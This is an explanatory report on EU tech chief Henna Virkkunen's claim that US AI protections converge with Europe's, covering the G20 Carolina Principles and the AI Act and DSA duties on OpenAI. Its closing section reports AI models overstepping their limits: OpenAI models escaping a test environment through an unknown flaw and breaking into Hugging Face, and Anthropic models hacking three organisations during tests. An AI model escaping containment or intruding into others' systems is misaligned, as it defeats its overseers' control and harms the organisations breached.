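# The EU tech chief's claim that AI guardrails will come to the United States

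## What Virkkunen said at the G20 meeting in September 2026

In September 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's most senior technology official, argued that the EU and US systems for regulating artificial intelligence differ less than they appear to, because Americans often get similar protections through the courts. She spoke as a guest of the US government at a G20 meeting where her hosts were pressing other countries not to write new AI rules. The EU has a general AI law, the AI Act of 2024, and a separate law on online platforms and search engines, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The US Congress has passed no AI law as broad as the AI Act. Companies in the United States are instead subject to state laws, lawsuits, and arrangements they make with the federal government.

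Journalists covering the meeting called these protections "guardrails". A guardrail here means any requirement that limits how companies build, release or use an AI system, whether it comes from a statute, a court order or an agreement with government.

### The speaker and the meeting

Virkkunen, a Finnish politician, has been the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty since December 2024. The Commission, the EU's executive arm, proposes European laws and enforces some of them directly. It can demand information from companies and fine them under the DSA and under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks, such as the one behind ChatGPT). Virkkunen helps to run one of the two systems, so she is not a neutral observer of them.

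Virkkunen spoke at the G20 Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, held on 1–2 September 2026. The G20 is a forum of nineteen large economies, the EU and the African Union, and the United States holds its rotating presidency in 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation* listed Japan, Germany, France, India and South Korea among the countries sending ministers. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, and Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, hosted the meeting. The heads of several American technology companies also spoke, including Elon Musk of SpaceX, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

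Relations between the US and the EU over technology policy were already poor. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Star, said the Trump administration had been using tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease digital rules that the largest American companies dislike. The Commission was still applying its digital rules as the meeting approached. The Next Web's *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway* noted that the Commission had brought ChatGPT under the DSA's stricter duties on 31 August and had sent its first information requests under the AI Act to more than 30 AI providers the next day, as the ministers were gathering.

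### Her words and the journalists' words

Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026) has the fullest direct quotation from Virkkunen. She told the outlet that on technology, "in the USA the culture is different". She said protections there are often "coming via court cases", "but often very similar things anyway, very similar concerns". She also rejected a sharp contrast: "I don't see that this is so like black and white."

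The Next Web's article has a second set of quotations from Virkkunen. In these, she describes the differences as "not so big" in practice. She said Europe has "regulation in advance", whereas American protections "are often coming with the court cases". The Next Web credits the conversation to Axios, but Axios's own article has no such passage. The quotations more likely come from an interview with the news agency AFP. AFP's French story of 3 September, which Boursorama ran as *Régulation de la tech* (2026), has the phrase "pas si grandes" ("not so big") in quotation marks in its headline. AFP's English version, which Digital Journal ran as *Europe, US closer than they look on tech rules* (2026), went out on the evening of 2 September. Virkkunen may have used the same line with more than one reporter. The substance is the same in each version.

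These sentences are cautious. Virkkunen says "often" both times she mentions court cases, so she is describing a tendency, and every verb is in the present tense. The similarity she asserts is also partly one of "concerns", which is weaker than a similarity of protections, because two governments can be equally worried about what chatbots do to teenagers and still respond very differently.

The coverage made stronger claims than Virkkunen did. Axios put "inevitable" in its headline, but none of her quoted sentences contains the word or the idea. In its opening line, The Next Web had her saying that the United States will get guardrails whatever the administration says about them. Its headline described guardrails as "coming to the US anyway", meaning in spite of the government in Washington. Virkkunen did use the word "anyway", but she meant that the protections come out similar even though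 the route is different. The journalists turned her observation about legal culture into a forecast about a political fight.

Axios summarised Virkkunen as saying that American safeguards are starting to emerge through state laws and court cases, and The Next Web wrote that she counted hundreds of rules at state level. Neither outlet quotes her on state laws. There is no particular reason to doubt that she made the point, but in her quoted remarks she bases her argument only on the courts.

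AFP's summary also goes further than her quoted words in another way. According to the French version, she held that the American justice system ends up getting from companies what Europe imposes on them, which would mean that the results are the same or nearly the same.

Virkkunen was talking about "technologies", and AFP presented her remarks as being about tech rules in general. Axios and The Next Web narrowed them to AI. The most prominent American example that week had little to do with AI. In August Meta had settled with 51 state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers, who can sue companies on behalf of residents) and agreed to limit teenagers' time on Instagram and Facebook. The settlement is a good example of courts producing technology rules, but whether the same thing happens with AI models needs separate evidence.

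In the remarks that Axios, The Next Web and Bloomberg quoted in September, Virkkunen does not say that other countries will follow Europe's model, although that claim is sometimes made alongside hers. AFP's headline and summary are only about American courts. Her argument could hold even if Americans never looked at European law, because courts in both places could arrive at similar rules by responding to the same harms.

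Virkkunen told Bloomberg, with recent attacks by rogue AI models in mind, that AI was creating new threats and that governments "should work together" to prepare for such risks, though "it's not easy to agree among so many different countries". She told Axios that the EU was working on its own "blueprint" for testing models before release and giving trusted partners access to them, and was discussing the subject with the G7, a smaller group of wealthy democracies. The EU and the United States are both still working out what to do in this area.

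Her comparison may be partly diplomatic. The Commission faces tariff threats over its digital laws, so it has an interest in describing them as similar to the rules American companies face at home. She has also been promoting Europe as a place to do business, and told Axios that its rules should become "easier, simpler, faster". Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), based on an interview in Rio de Janeiro in June, had already described her as trying to raise competitiveness while keeping some of the world's toughest technology rules. The Next Web added that the EU had agreed in May to scale back the AI Act and delay some of its obligations until December 2027, which narrows the gap between European and American rules from the European side. She may still be right, but her word is weak evidence, and the claim has to be judged by what courts and legislatures have done.

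Others with less at stake have said similar things. *Europe must drastically adapt enforcement strategy against Big Tech*, a commentary published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argued that Europe and the United States have essentially the same underlying values (no misleading, no discrimination, no unfair competition) and differ only in how they regulate. *How Wide is the Atlantic?*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's summary of a 2026 university event, concluded from the event's two talks that there is more convergence than people commonly appreciate.

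### Regulation in advance and liability after harm

Virkkunen contrasted two legal techniques. *Regulation in advance*, which lawyers call *ex ante* regulation, consists of duties that apply before anyone has suffered harm and that a regulator enforces. *Liability after harm*, or *ex post* liability, consists of payments or orders that a court imposes once harm has occurred or someone alleges that it has.

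Suppose a company offers a chatbot that teenagers use. Under regulation in advance, a statute might require the company to assess the risks to minors before launch and keep a record of the assessment. If it skips the assessment, the regulator can fine it even if no teenager has been harmed. Under liability after harm, the company decides for itself how to launch. If a teenager is then hurt, the family or a state attorney general sues and has to persuade a court that the company broke an existing legal duty and that the breach caused the injury. The penalty follows the misconduct in both cases, but it is triggered by a missed duty in the first and by an actual or alleged injury in the second.

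The two techniques overlap in practice. Companies that expect lawsuits may take precautions before anyone sues. A settlement can also govern a company's future conduct. When a judge enters it as a court order, which American lawyers call a consent judgment, the company has to follow its terms for years, and the court can punish a breach. A lawsuit about past harm can therefore lead to something much like regulation in advance, though only for one company.

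State laws don't fit Virkkunen's contrast well. A California or New York statute that obliges AI developers to publish safety plans or report incidents is also regulation in advance, so the American side of her comparison contains two different approaches. If most American guardrails turn out to come from state legislatures, the United States will be regulating in advance too, but piecemeal, and the notable difference from Europe will be which level of government does it.

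The Meta settlement also shows that the United States sometimes obtains commitments from companies before Europe does. The Brussels Times' *EU says Meta should step up teen protection following historic US fine* (2026) reported that on 27 August, the day after Meta agreed to the American terms, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters it was "now up to the company" to make the same commitments in the EU. The Commission was still asking for what the American settlement had obtained, whereas AFP had described American courts as obtaining what Europe already imposes.

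### What the Americans argued at the same meeting

Kratsios opened for the hosts on 1 September. He told the ministers that they did not need to approach each innovation in isolation, or to treat every new technology as "a first-of-its-kind policy problem", according to a Reuters report, Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). The reasoning is that governments have dealt with new technologies many times and already have laws in areas such as fraud, product safety, medicine and banking. Those laws still apply when somebody uses AI for a regulated activity, so a new statute about AI itself would mostly duplicate them.

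The argument is reasonable for many uses of AI. A bank that unlawfully discriminates in lending breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model makes the decision. The argument is weaker for properties of the model itself, such as an ability to find and exploit software flaws, which no existing sector regulator is responsible for checking. Kratsios left some room for rules on these by saying that countries signing up would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", so the disagreement with Europe is about how much of AI is novel.

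Musk went further when Kratsios asked him what foreign governments should and should not do. He answered that they should keep an environment "relatively free of regulation", in which "new things must be default legal as opposed to default illegal", and complained that things in the EU are generally "default illegal". This is too crude a description of regulation in advance. A law can ban a product until a regulator approves it, but it can also let a company launch without permission and require it to do things such as test the product, keep records or report to a regulator. Musk's complaint makes more sense as one about cost and delay, and he went on to say that European regulation "slows it down".

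Huang advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", because the technology is still in its formative stages. He said companies should be responsible for making their products safe. Of the American positions, this is the nearest to a defence of liability after harm, although Huang spoke of narrow regulation and did not mention courts. Rules written for imagined dangers may miss the real ones, but hypothetical harms can also become real. Reuters mentioned in the same report that a rogue OpenAI agent had recently compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Until then, an AI system breaking into another company's computers during a test had been the standard example of a theoretical harm. A government that had followed Huang's advice would have had no rules in place for it and would only now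 be starting to write them.

The American side also had commercial and strategic motives. Reuters observed that its goals largely matched the views of the biggest AI companies, nearly all of them American, which want either fewer rules abroad or a hand in shaping them. Vivek Chilukuri, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the advance of Chinese models had made the administration more anxious to keep the rest of the world "within the American tech ecosystem". Not every guest agreed with the hosts. Before the meeting, a Canadian government spokesperson said Canada's delegation would argue for balancing innovation with "public trust and safety".

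The administration also oversees AI at home to some extent, reviewing some advanced models before release under a voluntary framework. Altman confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had "of course" submitted one.

### The Carolina Principles

The meeting's main product was *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies*, a non-binding, four-page G20 text. Lutnick announced it on 2 September and said every G20 member supported it. It has 24 points in three parts. Most cover subjects such as research funding, testing facilities, public procurement and training, and neither restrict nor permit regulation. The points relevant to Virkkunen's argument are in part III, on technology adoption.

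In point 1 the ministers aim to apply existing sector-specific regulation to emerging technologies "where appropriate". A medicines agency, for example, would handle AI in medicine, using the expertise and enforcement tools it already has. Under point 2, governments should aim any new rules at "novel considerations", meaning problems that existing laws do not deal with properly, and should fill gaps instead of duplicating protections. Under point 3, they should rely on existing legal frameworks "where possible" for clarity. Regulators have flexibility where those frameworks do not fit neatly, provided that their approach stays clear, stable and predictable. Under point 6, governments should consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", among other factors. This means that when they weigh a rule that would delay a useful product, they should count what people lose by waiting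 as well as what they gain in safety.

These points lean towards the American view, mainly by making existing law the starting point. But they don't constrain a government that disagrees, because there is no test for when existing law is adequate and nobody to apply one. A European official can sincerely say that the AI Act addresses novel considerations and fills gaps, and Kratsios can sincerely disagree.

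Several news reports made the text sound stronger than it is. Bloomberg wrote that it calls on countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance", and TechRepublic ran the headline *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*. The adopted text does not mention new regulators in its preamble or any of its 24 points, and neither does the longer statement that G20 (2026) ministers issued the same day. Before the text was final, a White House official told Reuters that the United States would press members not to set up new organisations to oversee AI. Most likely, the United States did not get this request into the text, and some reporters mistook the request for the result.

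Kratsios's wording on the first day hints at a similar softening. He said that signatories would "reserve" new regulation for novel considerations, but the ministers agreed only to "focus" it there. Reserving it would rule out new regulation for anything else, while focusing it only sets a priority. This is weak evidence, though, because Kratsios may have been speaking loosely.

The EU's endorsement of the text seems consistent with keeping the AI Act. The preamble calls on members "to develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing emerging technologies, and asks for flexible application in view of each member's legal framework. The ministerial statement supports "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" where appropriate, and the EU itself usually describes the AI Act as "risk-based". By September 2026 the Act had also been in force for two years, so the principle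 of relying on existing legal frameworks should apply to both the Act and the office that the Commission set up to enforce it.

China's endorsement also suggests that the document requires little of the governments that endorsed it, because their systems differ so much. China requires providers of many generative AI services to register them with the state before offering them to the public, which is a rather strict form of advance regulation.

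TechRepublic raised the more practical worry that relying on existing rules shifts the work to agencies poorly equipped to deal with autonomous systems. If so, the Principles could weaken protection without forbidding anything, because governments would assign AI to regulators who cannot examine it.

The ministers' preference for existing law is still compatible with Virkkunen's argument. American courts apply existing law to new technology when somebody sues an AI company under consumer-protection or product-liability rules that are much older than the product. The ministers' text does not discourage those lawsuits, so an American official can endorse all of it and oppose every new AI statute while guardrails continue to arrive by the route Virkkunen described.

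The ministers passed the Principles to the G20 leaders for formal adoption at the summit President Trump is to host at his golf club in Doral, Florida. The US government had announced the summit for 14–15 December 2026, so in early December only the ministers had endorsed the text.

### Three claims in one

The statement that guardrails are coming to the United States anyway, as reported in headlines, combines three claims. Each can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

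- *Similar rules are arriving in the United States.* This is the part closest to what Virkkunen said. Testing it means setting American court orders, settlements and state statutes beside the European duties and looking for matches, with AI kept apart from social media. The Next Web looked at the Meta settlement and declared that it was convergence. That is fair enough for teenagers' screen time at one company. It leaves open whether anything in American law corresponds to, say, the AI Act's duties on the developers of the most capable models.

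- *They will arrive whatever Washington wants.* This is the "inevitable" of the Axios headline, and Virkkunen's quoted remarks do not contain it. It is a question about power inside the American system. Under the rule called preemption, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress could in principle sweep away state AI statutes that already exist. Guardrails that a single act of Congress can remove are not inevitable, however many of them there are. The answer turns on whether Congress would pass such an act, how much the president can do without one, and whether lawsuits under older law would survive it.

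- *They protect people about as well as European rules do.* AFP's summary comes near to this, and it is what gives the comparison its political use: if the results are equivalent, Europe's way of regulating is no heavier a burden than America's, and America's is no less safe than Europe's. It is also the hardest of the three to establish. Two rules can have the same wording and differ in how many companies they bind, how soon they take effect, and whether anyone has the staff to enforce them. A court order that comes after an injury does nothing for the person already injured, while a duty in advance that no regulator checks may do nothing for anybody.

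## How the European Union regulates AI in advance

OpenAI is a useful example because both of the main laws apply to it. The AI Act places duties on it as a developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and ChatGPT falls under the DSA's stricter rules because enough Europeans use it to search the web. OpenAI has to notify the Commission, do certain safety work and keep records, but neither law requires it to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model. The Commission can ask for the records and punish the company for anything missing.

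### How the AI Act classifies a model

The duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a general-purpose AI model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a company based in San Francisco can be a provider, and releasing a model in the EU through a download or a cloud service counts as putting it on the market.

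The Commission sorts models mainly by how much computation went into training them, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ operations and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold that matters for OpenAI is a hundred times higher, at 10²⁵ operations. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the law presumes that a model trained with more than that has "high impact capabilities", which make it a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

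As a rule of thumb, training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. A model with one billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or close to 10²³. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on the same text needs about 10²⁵.

Compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can calculate it before anyone has tested the model. Because better training methods can produce an equally capable model with less compute, the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission must also adjust the threshold when advances in technology make it out of date.

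OpenAI must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that one will, so the notice can be due before training ends. The company may argue in the notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should be exempt from the extra duties. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold.

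Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This spares most small firms a lot of paperwork. It also means that a company can remove the safety training from a downloadable model without becoming a provider, because doing so takes far less compute than the threshold.

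### What the developer has to do

*Article 53*, as published by the European Commission, sets the basic duties for every general-purpose model. A developer such as OpenAI must document how it trained and tested the model, and give that documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on request. It must tell companies that build products on the model what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

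Article 55 adds the duties for systemic-risk models, and these are the ones that come closest to safety regulation:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do dangerous things;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

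The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the large-scale harms in question: cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Article 55, as worded in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the developer to consider risks from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The law therefore also covers risks that arise inside the developer's own laboratory, at least once it sells the model in Europe.

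The Act doesn't specify how good a model may be at finding software flaws before the developer has to hold it back. The developer picks the tests, within the limits of the state of the art, and makes the first judgment about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### The code of practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns these broad duties into procedures. Signing is voluntary. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, but one that doesn't sign has to convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models.

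Under the safety chapter, OpenAI writes a framework that defines in advance which levels of risk it would consider unacceptable and what it would do if a model reached them. By the time it releases a model, it must send the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The code replaces the Act's "without undue delay" with deadlines for a first incident report: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

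This is more precise, but the company still sets its own limits. The AI Office can object that those limits are wrong, but it needs people who understand the tests as well as the company does to do so.

Most of the leading developers have signed the code. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Meta must still comply with the Act, but because it didn't sign, the Commission has to assess its methods without a common standard.

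### Who checks, and what a breach can cost

The duties on model developers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office could engage informally with developers before that date, and afterwards "can compel". The Office can now demand documents and access to a model for testing, and require a developer to reduce a risk. As a last resort, it can request that the developer restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.

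The European Commission can enforce each of these powers with fines. *Article 101*, in the Commission's edition, allows fines of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can fine a developer for breaking its duties, giving wrong or misleading information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a demand to reduce a risk. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and before deciding, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

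The Commission would rather not get that far. On its AI Act help site, it described "technical compliance dialogues", meaning private discussions with developers, as its "first tool of choice". It added that "in one important way, nothing changes in August". One argument for this approach is that the AI Office can learn more from engineers who speak freely than from lawyers preparing a defence, and can get a problem fixed in less time than a fine would take. But because the discussions are private, outsiders cannot tell whether a dialogue is working or the company is stalling.

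The gentle approach is partly a necessity because the AI Office has a small staff. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 people, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Those 72 people deal with every general-purpose model on the European market. A member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act has argued in European Business Review that the two units should have more than 200 people in total.

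Reports conflict about the office's extra staff. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote on 31 July that the Commission was adding 38 people to the office who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares had reported a day earlier that the Commission had only proposed the 38 posts and that they depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Soares's account is more specific about the procedure and is probably right, in which case the extra staff were not at work when enforcement began.

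### Banned uses, high-risk uses and labels

The rest of the AI Act regulates what people use AI for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk. The lowest level includes most AI systems and imposes few or no duties.

The Act's strictest rules ban nine practices, including manipulating people in harmful ways, scoring citizens on their social behaviour, reading employees' emotions at work, and building face-recognition databases by scraping pictures from the internet. The ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. Violations carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*.

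The Act allows high-risk uses but imposes heavier obligations on them, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These uses include software that sorts job applications, marks exams or decides who gets a loan, as well as safety components in infrastructure and medical devices. The obligations for high-risk uses are not yet in force.

Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. A chatbot has to tell users that they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake has to label it, and developers have to put machine-readable marks in their systems' output. Reed Smith, a law firm, noted that nobody has to label material made before that date.

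Soares reported several doubts about how much labels achieve. Lena-Maria Böswald, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said that AI has "significant persuasive power" even over people who know they are talking to a chatbot. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, pointed out that obvious satire stops being obvious once somebody reposts it elsewhere. Both objections seem right, and they show that the transparency rules address mistaken identity but do little about influence.

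The AI Office would also supervise OpenAI for most of this, because it oversees systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. National authorities supervise most other systems. The Commission has said that enforcement will depend on member states giving those authorities enough resources, so enforcement of the same rule may vary across the 27 countries.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

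The DSA classifies services by the size of their audience, not by training compute. The Commission normally designates an online platform or search engine as "very large", and supervises it directly, if it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search function, three and a half times the threshold for designation. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It designated Reddit and Roblox as platforms the same day, which brought the top tier to 28 services, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

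OpenAI has until January 2027, four months after notification, to meet the extra duties. It must assess and reduce the risks that the service will spread illegal content, harm minors or users' mental and physical health, or affect fundamental rights, elections and public security. It must also undergo independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish regular reports. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

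That is twice the maximum fine for a systemic-risk model under the AI Act. OpenAI could in principle be fined more for failing to assess how its search feature affects teenagers than for failing to assess whether its newest model helps people build weapons. The two laws were negotiated separately, and nobody seems to have ranked the dangers against each other.

Calling a chatbot a search engine takes some interpretation, because the DSA defines a search engine as a service that in principle lets people search the whole web. Vermeulen and Lemoine had argued since 2023 that ChatGPT would fit this definition once it could read the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026), they take the decision as confirmation that the law can cover services that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

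It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the search function is now subject to the duties, and that its 159.1 million users are only some of ChatGPT's users. Search Engine Journal read the decision as designating "ChatGPT itself". The difference matters for minors because a distressed teenager may talk to ChatGPT for hours without using web search, and OpenAI could argue that the DSA's duties do not apply to that conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect the Commission's supervision to settle many such questions over the coming months.

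### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new AI Act powers in August 2026, when the AI Office sent its first requests for information. The requests went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU. The Next Web gave the date as 1 September, but the news site Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August, based on an interview with Virkkunen, which supports the earlier date.

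The figure of more than 30 companies in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* refers to requests about copyright. The Commission wrote to developers who had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Euractiv had found earlier that many developers gave only sketchy summaries or none, a year after the duty began to apply.

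The Commission sent the safety questions to a smaller group, which Virkkunen said included some developers of the "most advanced" models. She did not name them. The Commission asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. She said some developers received no such request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months.

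A company has to answer the Commission's request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another request and then impose a fine. On 1 September, Virkkunen wrote that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies meet their obligations, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

Neither the companies nor the Commission appears to have published any answers, and by early December 2026 there was no public report of an AI Act fine on a model developer. The absence of fines proves little so far, because four months is a short time for a procedure that includes preliminary findings and a hearing. Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for firm enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months were "likely to set the tone for years". That period ends around February 2027.

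### The simplification law of 2026

EU legislators were postponing part of the Act while the AI Office prepared to enforce another part. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 in its resolution *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, and governments gave their final approval on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the main high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

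The calendar now looks like this:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date after the 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
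| Ban on AI-made non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for models released before 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The law also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, leaving AI requirements for machinery to the rules on machine safety. Where laws on products such as toys, lifts and medical devices already contain similar AI requirements, the Commission can limit the Act's application to avoid duplication. The law gave national authorities until August 2027 to set up "sandboxes", supervised environments where companies can test new systems. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported these changes, along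 with a clearer division of labour between the AI Office and national authorities.

The main practical reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The Act states its high-risk duties in general terms, and European standards bodies are supposed to translate them into specifications that engineers can follow, but they missed their 2025 deadline. Regulators presume that a company complies if it meets an official standard. Without standards, a firm selling recruitment software would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or oversight meant, at the risk of a fine. Frontier developers are in a better position because they can use the code of practice until a standard for their models exists.

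The postponement complicates Virkkunen's comparison with the United States. Until December 2027, a European rejected for a job by an algorithm can rely on discrimination and data-protection laws that predate the AI Act, but not on the Act's high-risk rules. In this area, Europe, like the United States, is for now applying existing law to a new technology.

### Too heavy or too weak

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause in the Act's main obligations. Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that there would be no pause. Within five months the Commission had proposed one for the high-risk rules, which was less than the companies had asked for. On its help site, the Commission explained that consultations during 2025 had revealed "implementation challenges".

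The companies had a good point about standards. Their wider claim, that the Act holds European AI back, is harder to assess. The duties on systemic-risk models apply to perhaps a dozen developers, nearly all American or Chinese, so they can hardly explain why Europe has so few such developers. The high-risk rules could deter ordinary European businesses from using AI, but they haven't taken effect, so any harm so far comes from preparing for them and from uncertainty about what they will require.

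Critics on the other side think the EU is retreating. *Enforcement spotlight* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CFG, described industry and member states as demanding "deregulation through 'simplification'", with trade negotiations adding pressure from abroad. Just before enforcement began in 2026, researchers and civil-society groups wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories worried that the Commission would back down. Days before their letter, the Commission had announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, and President Trump had accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

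Critics are right that the EU has weakened its protection for people subject to high-risk systems, because it delayed the rules for those systems by 16 months. The criticism applies much less to frontier models. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amended Act, concluded that the law rolled back nothing already in force. The law also left the dates and duties for general-purpose models unchanged, so the rules for OpenAI are as strict as they were in 2024. Their enforcement depends on the AI Office's staff and on how much political trouble the Commission is willing to accept.

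### Rogue agents and the limits of the Act

The EU's rules faced an early test in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face. "We got lucky this time," Touzet told The Next Web after the break-in. On 31 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three organisations during tests. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small European technology firms, complained to Soares that Europe had responded with "silence" to the first autonomous intrusion on record.

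Regulation in advance did not prevent the incidents, although the duties to assess and reduce the risk of this kind of event had applied for almost a year and both companies had signed the code. Nobody was enforcing those duties yet, however, and the reporting requirement seems to have worked. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the AI Act, which gave the Commission information it might otherwise have had to get from the press. But notice after the event isn't the main thing people want from rules of this kind.

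The Commission's tone hardened on 11 September, when Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) observed in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in public in connection with specific incidents.

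Von der Leyen then pledged to rein in AI and set out a vision of Europe shaping the global race to develop it. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament had mixed reactions. Sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe.

This objection is stronger than the usual complaint that Europe regulates what it cannot build. The EU can set conditions for selling to about 450 million people, and few AI companies would give up that market lightly. But a recall only withdraws a model from European customers. The model can keep running in an American data centre, and an agent that escapes from a test there can reach a European hospital's computers as easily as an American one's. The EU's market power can reduce dangers that arise before release, or in models that are never released, only if developers change how they test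 everywhere in order to keep selling in Europe.

Virkkunen was more confident, saying in an October interview that Europe is "well equipped" for the safety and security of very capable models because the AI Act "covers the whole life cycle of these models". The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported her view that existing rules are adequate for rogue agents. She said regulators were giving developers guidance on how to validate their models and how much time to allow for it, with advice from the panel of 60 independent experts.

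Outside experts had been less sure. In May, Tech Policy Press had published a commentary titled *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents*. Touzet's criticism is about enforcement. She wants the AI Office to focus its small staff on the few companies with the most capable models, and to start with risks such as cyberattacks instead of waiting for a major incident. She also warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible warning of them yet.

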